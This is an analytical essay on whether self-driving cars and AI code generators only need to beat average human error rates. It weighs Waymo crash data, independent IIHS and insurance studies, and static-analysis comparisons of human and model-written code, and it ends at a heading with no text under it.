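# Acceptable Error Rates for Self-Driving Cars and AI Code Generators, Judged against Human Performance

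## The argument that a machine need only beat the average human

Many engineers and commentators hold that a machine's errors are tolerable once it errs less often than the average human doing the same work. The argument developed around self-driving cars, which do all the driving within set conditions with nobody at the wheel. Its proponents accept that these cars crash, but consider the crashes tolerable because people crash more often. Programmers have since applied the same reasoning to AI code generators, which are language models, or agents built on them, that write or change software from instructions. They consider bugs in machine-written code tolerable if a human programmer would have left more.

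Yevgeniy Brikman, a programmer, made this argument for cars in a January 2016 blog post. He was answering a Twitter joke in which someone listed printers and voice assistants that work only some of the time, then promised that his self-driving car would be perfect. Brikman applied the joke to human drivers, who pay attention "often" and check their blind spots "sometimes". Nearly 1.3 million people were dying on the roads each year, and he thought self-driving cars could cut accidents by 90%. "Some people will die as a result of a programmer error," he wrote, but he accepted those deaths because he expected them to be few compared with the deaths from human error.

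At the time this was a forecast. Brikman's evidence was a video of Tesla's driver-assistance system avoiding an accident and the fact that a computer does not get drunk, get tired or text. The latter is weaker support than it looks, because a machine without these human failings may have other failings.

Ten years later, people who make the argument can point to results from real driving. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, claims a more than ten-fold cut in serious-injury crashes. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, wrote in The New York Times that such figures create a "public health imperative" to deploy the cars quickly. *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* quotes his essay and finds the data compelling, but cautions that the cars had been driving in four warm cities with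 almost no snow. A pedestrian who writes rwblog, and whom drivers nearly hit at least once a week, looked at the slow progress on road deaths and wondered, "maybe Waymo is good enough?"

### From cars to code

Some writers extend the argument from cars to code. In *Why AI-Generated Code Now Beats 80% of Human Programmers*, TonyBai observes that one robotaxi crash makes headlines while human drivers cause far more accidents, and concludes that AI need only fail less often than the average human to improve software development. His evidence is Brikman's list with programmers in place of drivers. He argues that tired people skip error handling, give variables meaningless names and leave out tests, whereas a model follows the style guide every time.

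In 2026, Randy Ng, a developer and writer, named this reasoning the Waymo Rule. A developer who follows it asks whether a piece of AI code is better than what they would have written, rather than whether it is correct. According to *AI Code Doesn't Need to Be Perfect*, Ng still wants the output checked with static analysis, in which a tool inspects code for known kinds of mistake without running it, and held to limits on complexity, which a tool such as Lizard can measure. He also keeps property-based testing, in which the developer states a rule that the code must always obey and a program generates hundreds of cases to look for one that breaks it.

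He gave up formal verification, the mathematical proof that code behaves as specified, although his earlier work had centred on it. He argued that models had improved so much that trusting them had become more practical than proving their code correct, and said he trusts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to get things right most of the time. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, instead expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. The trading firm Jane Street is building a formal-methods team, partly because models have made such work cheaper.

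The checks that Ng keeps, such as property-based tests and complexity limits, hold code to a fixed standard, whereas his rule compares it with what the developer would have written. Because the procedure produces no human version, the comparison depends on the developer's opinion of his or her own work. *AI Code Doesn't Need to Be Perfect* says that "better than human" is hard to measure unless someone ships both versions and compares the outcomes, and that static analysis misses errors that come from misunderstood requirements. Robotaxis are easier to compare with human drivers because both use the same streets and leave crash records.

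### How a self-driving car works, and who rides in one

A self-driving car has to work out what is around it, choose a path and steer along it many times a second. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how its cars do this. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, maps the surroundings in three dimensions. Cameras detect signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain or fog. A stored high-definition map supplies the fixed layout of the street, so the onboard computer can focus on changes such as detours. A small number of large neural networks use this information to propose a path. A separate validation layer checks the path against traffic law and the limits of physics, and acts as a backstop if the path risks a collision. Engineers also test the system in simulations where the surrounding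 traffic reacts to the car.

Some newer developers hope that more data and smarter models will make much of this machinery unnecessary. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, disagrees in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He worries that when a single network turns camera pixels directly into steering commands, nobody can easily tell how it reaches a decision.

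Cars of this kind count as Level 4 on the scale of the standards body SAE International. They need no human driver, but only within their operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, weather and hours for which their maker designed them and in which regulators allow them to drive. This domain can shrink suddenly, as it did in November 2026, when Waymo took its cars off freeways across the United States after a California ban, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). Waymo had already kept them off freeways for more than two months earlier that year. Although no one sits in the driver's seat, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California between July and September, about four times per hundred rides, according to Ben Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling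 Up* (2026).

The users are ordinary passengers who hail a car with an app. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities at the end of October 2026 (Joshua Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026), and Hubbard counts 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September. Waymo announced in October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now ride (*From the road*, 2026). Uber offered self-driving cars through its app in seven cities in August and planned to reach as many as 15 by the end of the year (Ece Yildirim, *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*, 2026).

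### How an AI code generator works, and who uses one

An AI code generator starts from a language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text and source code to predict which token (a word or a fragment of one) comes next. When a programmer asks for a function, the model writes it one token at a time. According to a book chapter published by Manning, the resulting code may be correct and even elegant, but it has no author whose intentions a reviewer could ask about. An agent runs the model in a loop, reading the project's files, editing them, running the tests, reading the error messages and trying again. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's agent Codex can open a website and test it much as a person would. Even so, Rohan Varma, who leads the team that builds Codex, said of its code, "If you assume it will work out of the box, it probably won't".

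People supervise AI code generators to very different degrees. Simon Willison quotes the developer of a Python tool named wrapture, who had an AI assistant write every line under his direction. The developer distinguished this from vibe coding, in which someone prompts once and hopes for the best because they cannot judge the result. Aaron Stannard writes in *Software 2.0* that he does not read the code of one security-critical project, and relies instead on thousands of automated test cases that run in under a minute.

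By the end of 2026, most of the software industry uses AI to write code. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new production code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving it (Morgan Blake, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, puts his company's share at 80%. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, replies in *A model that produces code which compiles and passes the tests* that code can pass the tests it receives and still be incorrect or insecure. The share is lower outside the AI companies. In a survey by Sonar, a firm that sells code verification, more than 1,100 developers said AI tools accounted for 42% of the code they committed, and 96% of them did not fully trust it (LeadDev, *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code*, 2026). Teams ship the code despite this distrust, and a study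 found that verification has not kept pace (Christian Cawley, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, 2026).

### Errors, harm and risk

An error is a wrong action or a wrong piece of code, whether or not it hurts anyone. Harm is the damage an error causes, such as an injury, a death, or a loss of money, data or service. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction has made an error but caused no harm. A defect is an error in written code, and it can exist for years before it causes harm. For example, a defect in how a program handles leap years may go unnoticed until the program has to process February 29.

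An error rate is the number of errors divided by the exposure, the amount of activity observed, such as miles driven or code changes released. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives typical rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Correct figures can differ depending on the unit of exposure. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, by Hubbard's numbers, Waymo's collisions in California fell by about 29% per ride but roughly 40% per mile, because the cars were driving many more miles with nobody aboard. Code has no unit as natural as the mile, and counting errors per line can rank a person and a machine differently from counting them per finished task if one of them writes longer programs.

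Errors also differ in severity, the amount of harm that follows when one occurs. Engineers combine the two quantities into risk, which in its simplest form is probability multiplied by severity. With several kinds of error, the harm to expect is

total harm = exposure × (rate₁ × severity₁ + rate₂ × severity₂ + …)

An invented example shows why the severities cannot drop out. Suppose that human drivers have ten scrapes per million miles, at $2,000 each, and one serious crash per ten million miles, at $1 million. Their expected harm is $120,000 per million miles. Now take a machine that has only four scrapes per million miles but two serious crashes per ten million. Its expected harm is $208,000. The machine makes fewer than half as many errors as the people and does nearly three-quarters more damage. (Waymo's own claims lean the other way, with a deeper cut in serious-injury crashes than TechSpot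 reports for crashes overall.)

The same software defect can be trivial or severe, depending on where it ends up. A wrong total in a script that someone runs once may waste a few minutes, but in a payroll system it can leave thousands of people without their wages. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, by strangecosmos, quotes remarks from October 2025 by Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI work at Tesla. He said self-driving took so long to get from an impressive demonstration to a product because the consequences of failure are so serious. He thought the same was true of production software, but not of a lot of vibe coding.

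### The four premises

With these terms the argument becomes four premises and a conclusion.

1. The machine's error rate is lower than the human's. This is false if the machine makes more errors per unit of exposure once both do equally hard work and someone counts their errors in the same way.
2. The average human is the right benchmark. This is false if people are entitled to expect the standard of somebody better than average, such as a sober and attentive driver.
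3. A lower error rate means less harm in total. This is false if the machine's errors are more severe, or if people use the machine so much that its fewer errors per unit add up to more errors overall.
4. Less harm in total is enough to make the remaining errors acceptable. This is false if something besides the total counts, for instance who suffers the harm or how easily the maker could have prevented it.

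Conclusion: the machine's remaining errors are acceptable.

Premises 1 and 3 are factual claims that evidence can in principle settle. Premises 2 and 4 are judgements about what people owe one another, which driving data can't settle. Public argument still centers on premise 1. David Zipper, writing for Bloomberg, reported that independent researchers were unconvinced that self-driving cars crash less than people. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answered that Waymo's cars endanger people roughly 80% to 90% less often. Even if that reply is entirely right, it establishes premise 1 only for one company's cars on the roads where they drive, and someone who accepts all its figures can still reject the conclusion.

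The informal versions of the argument leave the later premises unstated. Brikman goes straight from fewer deaths to acceptable deaths without discussing premise 4. Ng's rule applies to one piece of code at a time, so it doesn't account for volume. A developer may judge correctly that each function is better than the one they would have written, and then ship five times as many functions. The rule also alters premise 2, because it compares the code with what the particular developer using it would have written. A novice and an expert can therefore both apply it honestly and reach opposite verdicts on the same code.

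If one of the argument's premises is false, the argument fails, but the machine's errors may still be acceptable. A code generator that writes worse code than the average professional can still be a sensible tool for a prototype that nobody relies on. Errors there do almost no harm, so it hardly matters how well a human would have done.

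## Measuring self-driving cars against human drivers

At least one company's robotaxis have driven enough miles to test the first premise. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing which crashes and miles to compare.

### How to build a crash rate

Researchers sort crashes by severity. The broadest count includes any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turns into a car park. Narrower counts include only crashes that were reported to the police, or those that involved an airbag deployment, an injury, a serious injury, or a death. A broad count has more crashes in it, so a difference between two drivers shows up sooner, but it depends on which crashes people report. Deaths matter most and are almost always recorded, but they are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without enough of them to compare.

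Crash rates usually include crashes regardless of who was at fault. In June 2026, a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and rear-ended a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, and Waymo had to file a federal report, which The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces. A crash like this counts toward Waymo's rate like any other. This is fairer because the human figures also include drivers who were hit while stopped at a red light.

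The human and fleet rates also need to count the same thing. Published statistics often count crashes, whereas a robotaxi company counts how many of its own vehicles crashed, and the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 5.9 million crashes, 10.5 million crashed vehicles and 3.2 trillion miles, which works out to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

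Death rates also vary by type of road. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, calculated that the 2013 rate on rural local roads was 6.6 times the rate on urban interstates. A robotaxi that drives only in a city could look better or worse than the national average simply because of where it drives, so a fair comparison needs human data from the same kinds of road in the same places.

### Crashes that people never report

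The largest distortion comes from differences in reporting. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and until June 2025 that included almost any contact. Ordinary drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000. Many don't report even those crashes, partly to protect their insurance premiums. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The raw numbers therefore compare nearly every robotaxi contact with only about half of human drivers' crashes.

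A rule change on June 16, 2025 brought the companies' damage threshold closer to the one for ordinary drivers, but a gap remains. A company that hides a crash risks trouble with its regulator, and a robotaxi has expensive external sensors, so damage from a minor collision can exceed the threshold.

To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, Waymo's analysts add an estimate of them when counting injuries and otherwise count only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag. Researchers at IIHS instead removed the robotaxi reports that an ordinary driver would probably never have filed.

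### Waymo's own figures

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver aboard, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives Waymo's rates. Its two columns of counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, so they are approximate.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction |
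|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts then weight the benchmark by where in each city the company's cars drive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that Waymo's first test areas in San Francisco were safer than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into denser districts, where the human benchmark was more than 30% above that average.

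For injuries, the analysts also assume that 32% of human drivers' crashes were never reported to the police. Without this assumption, the human rate drops from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction shrinks from 82% to about 74%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, so if anything they probably make human drivers look safer than they are. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, so chance could put the true reduction anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%.

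The benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the 95% is not evidence about freeway driving, which the company has since had to suspend in California. The analysts also cannot adjust for the time of day, because human mileage data come as annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow. The analysis also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. Police data treat human drivers the same way, but this method would not show whether robotaxis stop oddly and make other drivers swerve into each other more often than people do.

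Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, to 88 from an expected 169, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo's researchers have published two peer-reviewed papers using the same method. Jang (2026) summarises both in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system). The first, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. The second covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction at intersections.

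### The IIHS study

The strongest independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026). The three IIHS researchers took every company's federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, 1,692 records in all, and merged duplicates to get 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, and incidents that weren't real crashes, such as a parking-gate arm striking a car, which left 736.

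Three reviewers read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the door. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. Only 159 of the 736 crashes were judged reportable, even though the reviewers counted every "maybe" as a yes. The police had been involved in 68% of the crashes judged reportable and 16% of those rejected, so the judgements were related to actual police involvement. They probably kept more robotaxi crashes in the count than a strictly equal comparison with human drivers required.

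Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over 50 million miles. The human comparison came from police records for the same urban areas, without freeways, and covered 222 billion miles. Crashes per million miles were:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
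| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means very little, because the cars had two crashes in that distance and would have had 1.9 at the human rate. Waymo's cars have since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's benchmark.

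For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues had human mileage only for the whole urbanised area, which includes Oakland, while Waymo's cars kept roughly to the city itself, where streets are denser and crashes more common. The human mileage estimate also looks odd. It rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024 while the number of crashes fell slightly, which lowered the human crash rate from 2.72 to 2.03. The researchers suspected an error or a change in how the state reported its mileage, though their checks suggested that the jump didn't alter the overall conclusion.

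Teoh and colleagues estimate that San Francisco's human drivers are in 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while the rate in Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap, and most of the rest presumably comes from which streets and mileage each estimate includes. Waymo's cars have 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the first estimate and 90% fewer by the second, too wide a range for a precise figure for the city.

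Pooling the four areas makes little difference to the result, even though Waymo did a third of its driving in San Francisco and people did only an eighth of theirs there. Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each area lowers the human average from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, which changes the reduction from 68% to 67%.

### Cars with nobody inside

A human-driven car always has at least one occupant who can be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty when they crashed. Jang found that 66% of crashes with human drivers and 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, and attributed about 42% of the difference to empty vehicles. Some of Waymo's lower injury rate therefore comes from having no driver to injure rather than from better driving.

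Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a rough correction for the empty cars. Of the 33 occupied Waymo cars, 15 were in crashes that caused an injury or were of unknown severity. If the empty cars had been as likely to be in such a crash, the total would rise from 21 to about 29, and the reduction against human drivers would fall from 75% to about 65%. Waymo also says that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes.

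This correction is needed for comparing driving skill, but not for counting people hurt on the roads, because an empty car that injures nobody is a real benefit unless the empty trips add traffic.

### Insurance claims

Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers. People make these claims against a driver's insurer when they think the driver owes them money. Claims data avoid the reporting problem in police records and roughly reflect fault, so the Scottsdale car at its red light would probably not count. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, both still open at publication. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26, according to Waymo's announcement, as quoted by Human Progress. The human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

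The study also found that Waymo's cars had fewer claims than other recent cars. Compared with cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, many with automatic emergency braking and other driver aids, Waymo (2024) reported 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Claims data may be biased against Waymo, since people may settle a scrape privately with a neighbour but not with a company owned by Alphabet.

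### Other fleets

None of this applies to other companies' cars. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared San Francisco's early driverless fleets with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers', but the rate for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was much higher. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

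Outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that companies must disclose crashes but not miles, and that in July 2026 Waymo was the only major robotaxi operator voluntarily releasing its driverless mileage. Without mileage, a list of crashes cannot show whether a fleet is safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

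Jang compared how often driverless cars strike another car in rear-end collisions with how often they are struck, which doesn't require mileage data. In an ordinary two-car rear-end collision, one car strikes the other, so human drivers as a group do each equally often. The driverless cars struck another car about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Without Waymo the figure was 14, but there were so few crashes that the true value could be anywhere from zero to 45. This suggests that the other fleets also rarely drive into the car ahead, though a fleet can do well on this measure and still crash too often.

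Jang had a language model sort the crash reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way because it tended to follow the framing of the operators, who write the reports. Jang used the contact points instead. The IIHS researchers had to judge crashes from the same company-written accounts, though human readers may be less influenced by the framing.

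### What the mileage shows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any of the automated cars up to the end of 2024, but the cars had not driven far enough for this to be strong evidence of safety. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 50 million miles would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and none about one time in three.

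Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles would be enough. Suppose that a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, a fleet must drive so far that a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

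(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

In 2013 Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the fatality rate per mile, F, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and the required test distance, n, is 275 million miles. That distance looked out of reach in 2016, when Google's whole fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover it.

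Waymo's 271 million miles now come within a few million of that number, but the number applies only to a fleet with no deaths. By the same method, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 578 million. Waymo reports deaths only as part of its category of crashes with serious injury or worse. Its comparison therefore contains at most about three fatal crashes, but the published rates don't establish that there were none.

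The benchmark also changes over time. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, given by Scanlon and colleagues, the threshold drops to 250 million miles. Both rates count people killed on every kind of road, while a fleet's record counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets. At the IIHS rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were in none or one, that would show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Two crashes would fall just short of showing this, and three would fall well short. This assumes that the 2.2 rate holds for Waymo's present mix of cities, which is a guess. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths.

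Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Waymo would need more than fifty years to drive that far at its recent pace of four million miles a week. Injury rates can be tested with far fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without one are enough for the simplest test. This is why there is solid evidence on injury crashes but still little on deaths.

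Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the Waymo software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that the software avoids the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have. The simulation can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, because the sample contained only crashes that human drivers had.

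### Whether old miles count for new software

Waymo updates its software repeatedly, so its 271 million miles cover different versions, and those that drove the first 50 million miles are no longer in use. A new version might contain a fault that none of its predecessors had, so it is fair to question how much the overall record should reassure a passenger today.

Waymo drove more than four-fifths of the miles after the end of 2024. Its reported reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82% in its updates to December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026, as the cars, the software and the cities changed.

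Those totals are cumulative, so they could mask a bad quarter. Comparing them with the March counts in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) isolates the most recent miles. Between March and June, the number of injury crashes that Waymo claims to have avoided rose from 707 to 841. If the company did not revise its method in between, this implies, allowing for rounding, a reduction of between 80% and 86% over the latest 50 million miles, which is at least no worse than its earlier record.

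This makes the pooled record good evidence about Waymo's ability to keep releasing versions that crash less than people do, but weaker evidence about any single version. Researchers can study versions separately, and Scanlon and colleagues advise them to choose the study period before they look at the data, so that nobody can pick a flattering one. However, dividing the miles this way leaves fewer crashes in each group.

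How quickly Waymo could detect a harmful software update depends on the kind of harm. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes across the whole fleet, Waymo would need about 12 million miles, or three weeks of driving, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at 95% confidence. If the update doubled only the rate of serious-injury crashes, Waymo would need more than 700 million miles, or over three years, and would have replaced the software many times by then. For the worst crashes, the evidence that the current version is safe therefore comes mainly from the tests Waymo runs before each release and from what its engineers learn from individual crashes.

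## Measuring AI-written code against human-written code

The crash studies use the mile as their unit of comparison. A million miles of city driving exposes a person and a robotaxi to much the same hazards, and a bad enough mistake by either causes a crash immediately. Programming has no such unit, so researchers have to count something else to test the first premise for code.

### Why code has no equivalent of the mile

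Lines of code, which seem like the natural unit for an error rate, measure how much code someone has written, not how much it is used. One line in a popular app may run a billion times a day, while a line in an annual accounting report runs once a year.

fffej, who blogs about software, compares undiscovered bugs with what insurers call "incurred but not reported" claims, such as a Christmas car crash that the driver reports in January. Millions of users quickly find the bugs in a simple consumer app, but an obscure setting in a business system may hide one for years. Software teams learn from experience how long a release takes to settle down. fffej expects AI to make that experience unreliable, because people will write much more code without using proportionally more software. Each piece of code will then get less use, and its bugs will take longer to appear. If this is right, AI-written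 and human-written code could show equal numbers of bugs in the first months and still differ a great deal.

It is also hard to tell which code a model wrote. Unlike a crash report, which records who was driving, a source file rarely records who wrote each line, and developers often edit a model's output or paste it in without labeling it.

Developers also choose which work to give to AI. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found that commits (saved sets of changes) containing AI code touched fewer files and lines than human ones. Only 62% of the AI commits fell in the 30 days before a release, compared with 69% of the human commits. This resembles a robotaxi fleet that keeps to quiet streets, but researchers can't correct for it because nobody keeps records of how hard each programming task was.

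### What researchers count instead

Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks on which a model's code passes a set of tests. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) cites a pass rate of about 90% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises. Human programmers have no comparable score, because HumanEval's makers wrote a correct solution to each exercise and tested against it. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source projects, also lacks a human score. Its tests come from repairs that people had already made, so the human version passes by definition. Pass rates also depend on how thorough the tests are. Researchers who strengthened HumanEval's tests found that the original ones could overstate how often models were right.

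Most of the 2026 studies instead count the findings of static-analysis tools, often per thousand lines of code. The tools don't need to run the code, so researchers can check hundreds of thousands of functions by the same rules. But the tools have no information about what the code is for. They can miss a function that charges sales tax at the wrong rate and flag a correct one that has an unused variable. Some findings are also wrong. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) checked 99 of theirs by hand for *Debt Behind the AI Boom* and rejected 14.

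A company can also count the problems found per code review, but the count depends on the reviewer as well as the code. A careless reviewer makes bad code look good, and a long change tends to attract more comments than a short one. Reviewers who know that a model wrote the code may also read it differently.

Security researchers often report the share of code samples with a flaw. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites a test that 45% of AI-written samples failed. The result depends heavily on the prompts, which researchers tend to choose because they invite mistakes. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often AI-written code is flawed in ordinary use. People rarely write code for the same prompts, so there is usually no human rate to compare with.

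The closest software equivalents to crash counts are the share of releases that cause a failure and the number of production incidents, such as outages and data losses. But a release may combine dozens of changes by different people and tools, which makes it hard to trace a failure to one author. A team can also lower its failure rate per release just by splitting the same work into smaller releases. Incident counts leave out errors that nobody notices, such as a report that has been slightly wrong for years.

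### The same function written by a person and by a model

In the largest direct comparison, Improta and colleagues collected 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C for about 34,000 public projects. They asked three AI models to write each function again from its description, name and inputs, and checked all four versions with the same static-analysis tools.

The models were old by the end of 2026. DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 Turbo date from 2023, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from 2024, and gpt-oss-20B from 2025. Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the Python and Java versions and gpt-oss-20B wrote the C versions.

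The table shows the researchers' totals as rates. The rates per thousand lines are approximate because they are based on the average length of each author's functions.

| Language | Author | Defect findings per function | Defect findings per thousand lines | Functions with a security finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 1.50 | 118 | 5.6% |
| Python | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.65 | 95 | 8.0% |
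| Python | DeepSeek-Coder | 1.12 | 198 | 8.0% |
| Python | Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.02 | 279 | 5.7% |
| Java | Human | 0.91 | 65 | 3.0% |
| Java | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.73 | 81 | 8.2% |
| Java | DeepSeek-Coder | 1.09 | 144 | 19.6% |
| Java | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.56 | 81 | 6.1% |
| C | Human | 0.80 | 30 | 8.9% |
| C | gpt-oss-20B | 0.68 | 47 | 9.4% |
| C | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.99 | 141 | 9.1% |
| C | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.85 | 68 | 6.7% |

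The models' code has fewer defect findings per function than human code in five of the nine comparisons, but fewer per thousand lines in only one. The results differ because the models' functions are about half as long as the human ones.

Counting defects per function compares a human and a model on the same task, but the comparison is fair only if the shorter version does the whole job. Improta and colleagues suspect that it often doesn't, and that the models leave out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They had no way to test whether the nearly 800,000 functions worked, so they could not confirm this. An analyser also finds no defects in missing code, so the 19,612 empty Python functions that DeepSeek-Coder returned add nothing to its count.

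A single rule can reverse a comparison between human and AI code. Nearly half of the findings in human Python code come from a rule against using parts of a class whose names begin with an underscore, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. Without that rule, the human rate falls from 1.50 to about 0.80 findings per function, and DeepSeek-Coder goes from better than the humans to worse. In C, one common warning concerns neighbouring inputs of the same type, which are easy to swap by accident. The researchers gave the models the human-written function signatures, so a model that followed instructions triggered the same warning as the human code.

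The comparison also sets finished human code against a model's first attempt. The human functions came from published projects, where other people may already have corrected them, while the models had one try and could not run their code. But the models may have been trained on some of the human functions, which would make their versions look more like the human ones.

AI-written and human-written code differ more clearly in the kinds of mistakes than in the totals. The models often declared inputs they never used and left debugging output in Java code. In Python, GPT-3.5 Turbo's code had 13,419 findings for command injection, a flaw that can let an attacker run commands on the machine, compared with 2,243 in the human code. Human-written C had more buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

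Human-written C code had 13,565 security findings of the highest severity, more than twice as many as code from gpt-oss-20B or Qwen2.5-Coder. The models wrote shorter functions, which explains much of the gap. Per line of code, gpt-oss-20B's advantage shrinks to about 20% and Qwen's disappears. In 16% of cases, Qwen's C code was empty or the analysis tools couldn't read it.

### Newer models and security

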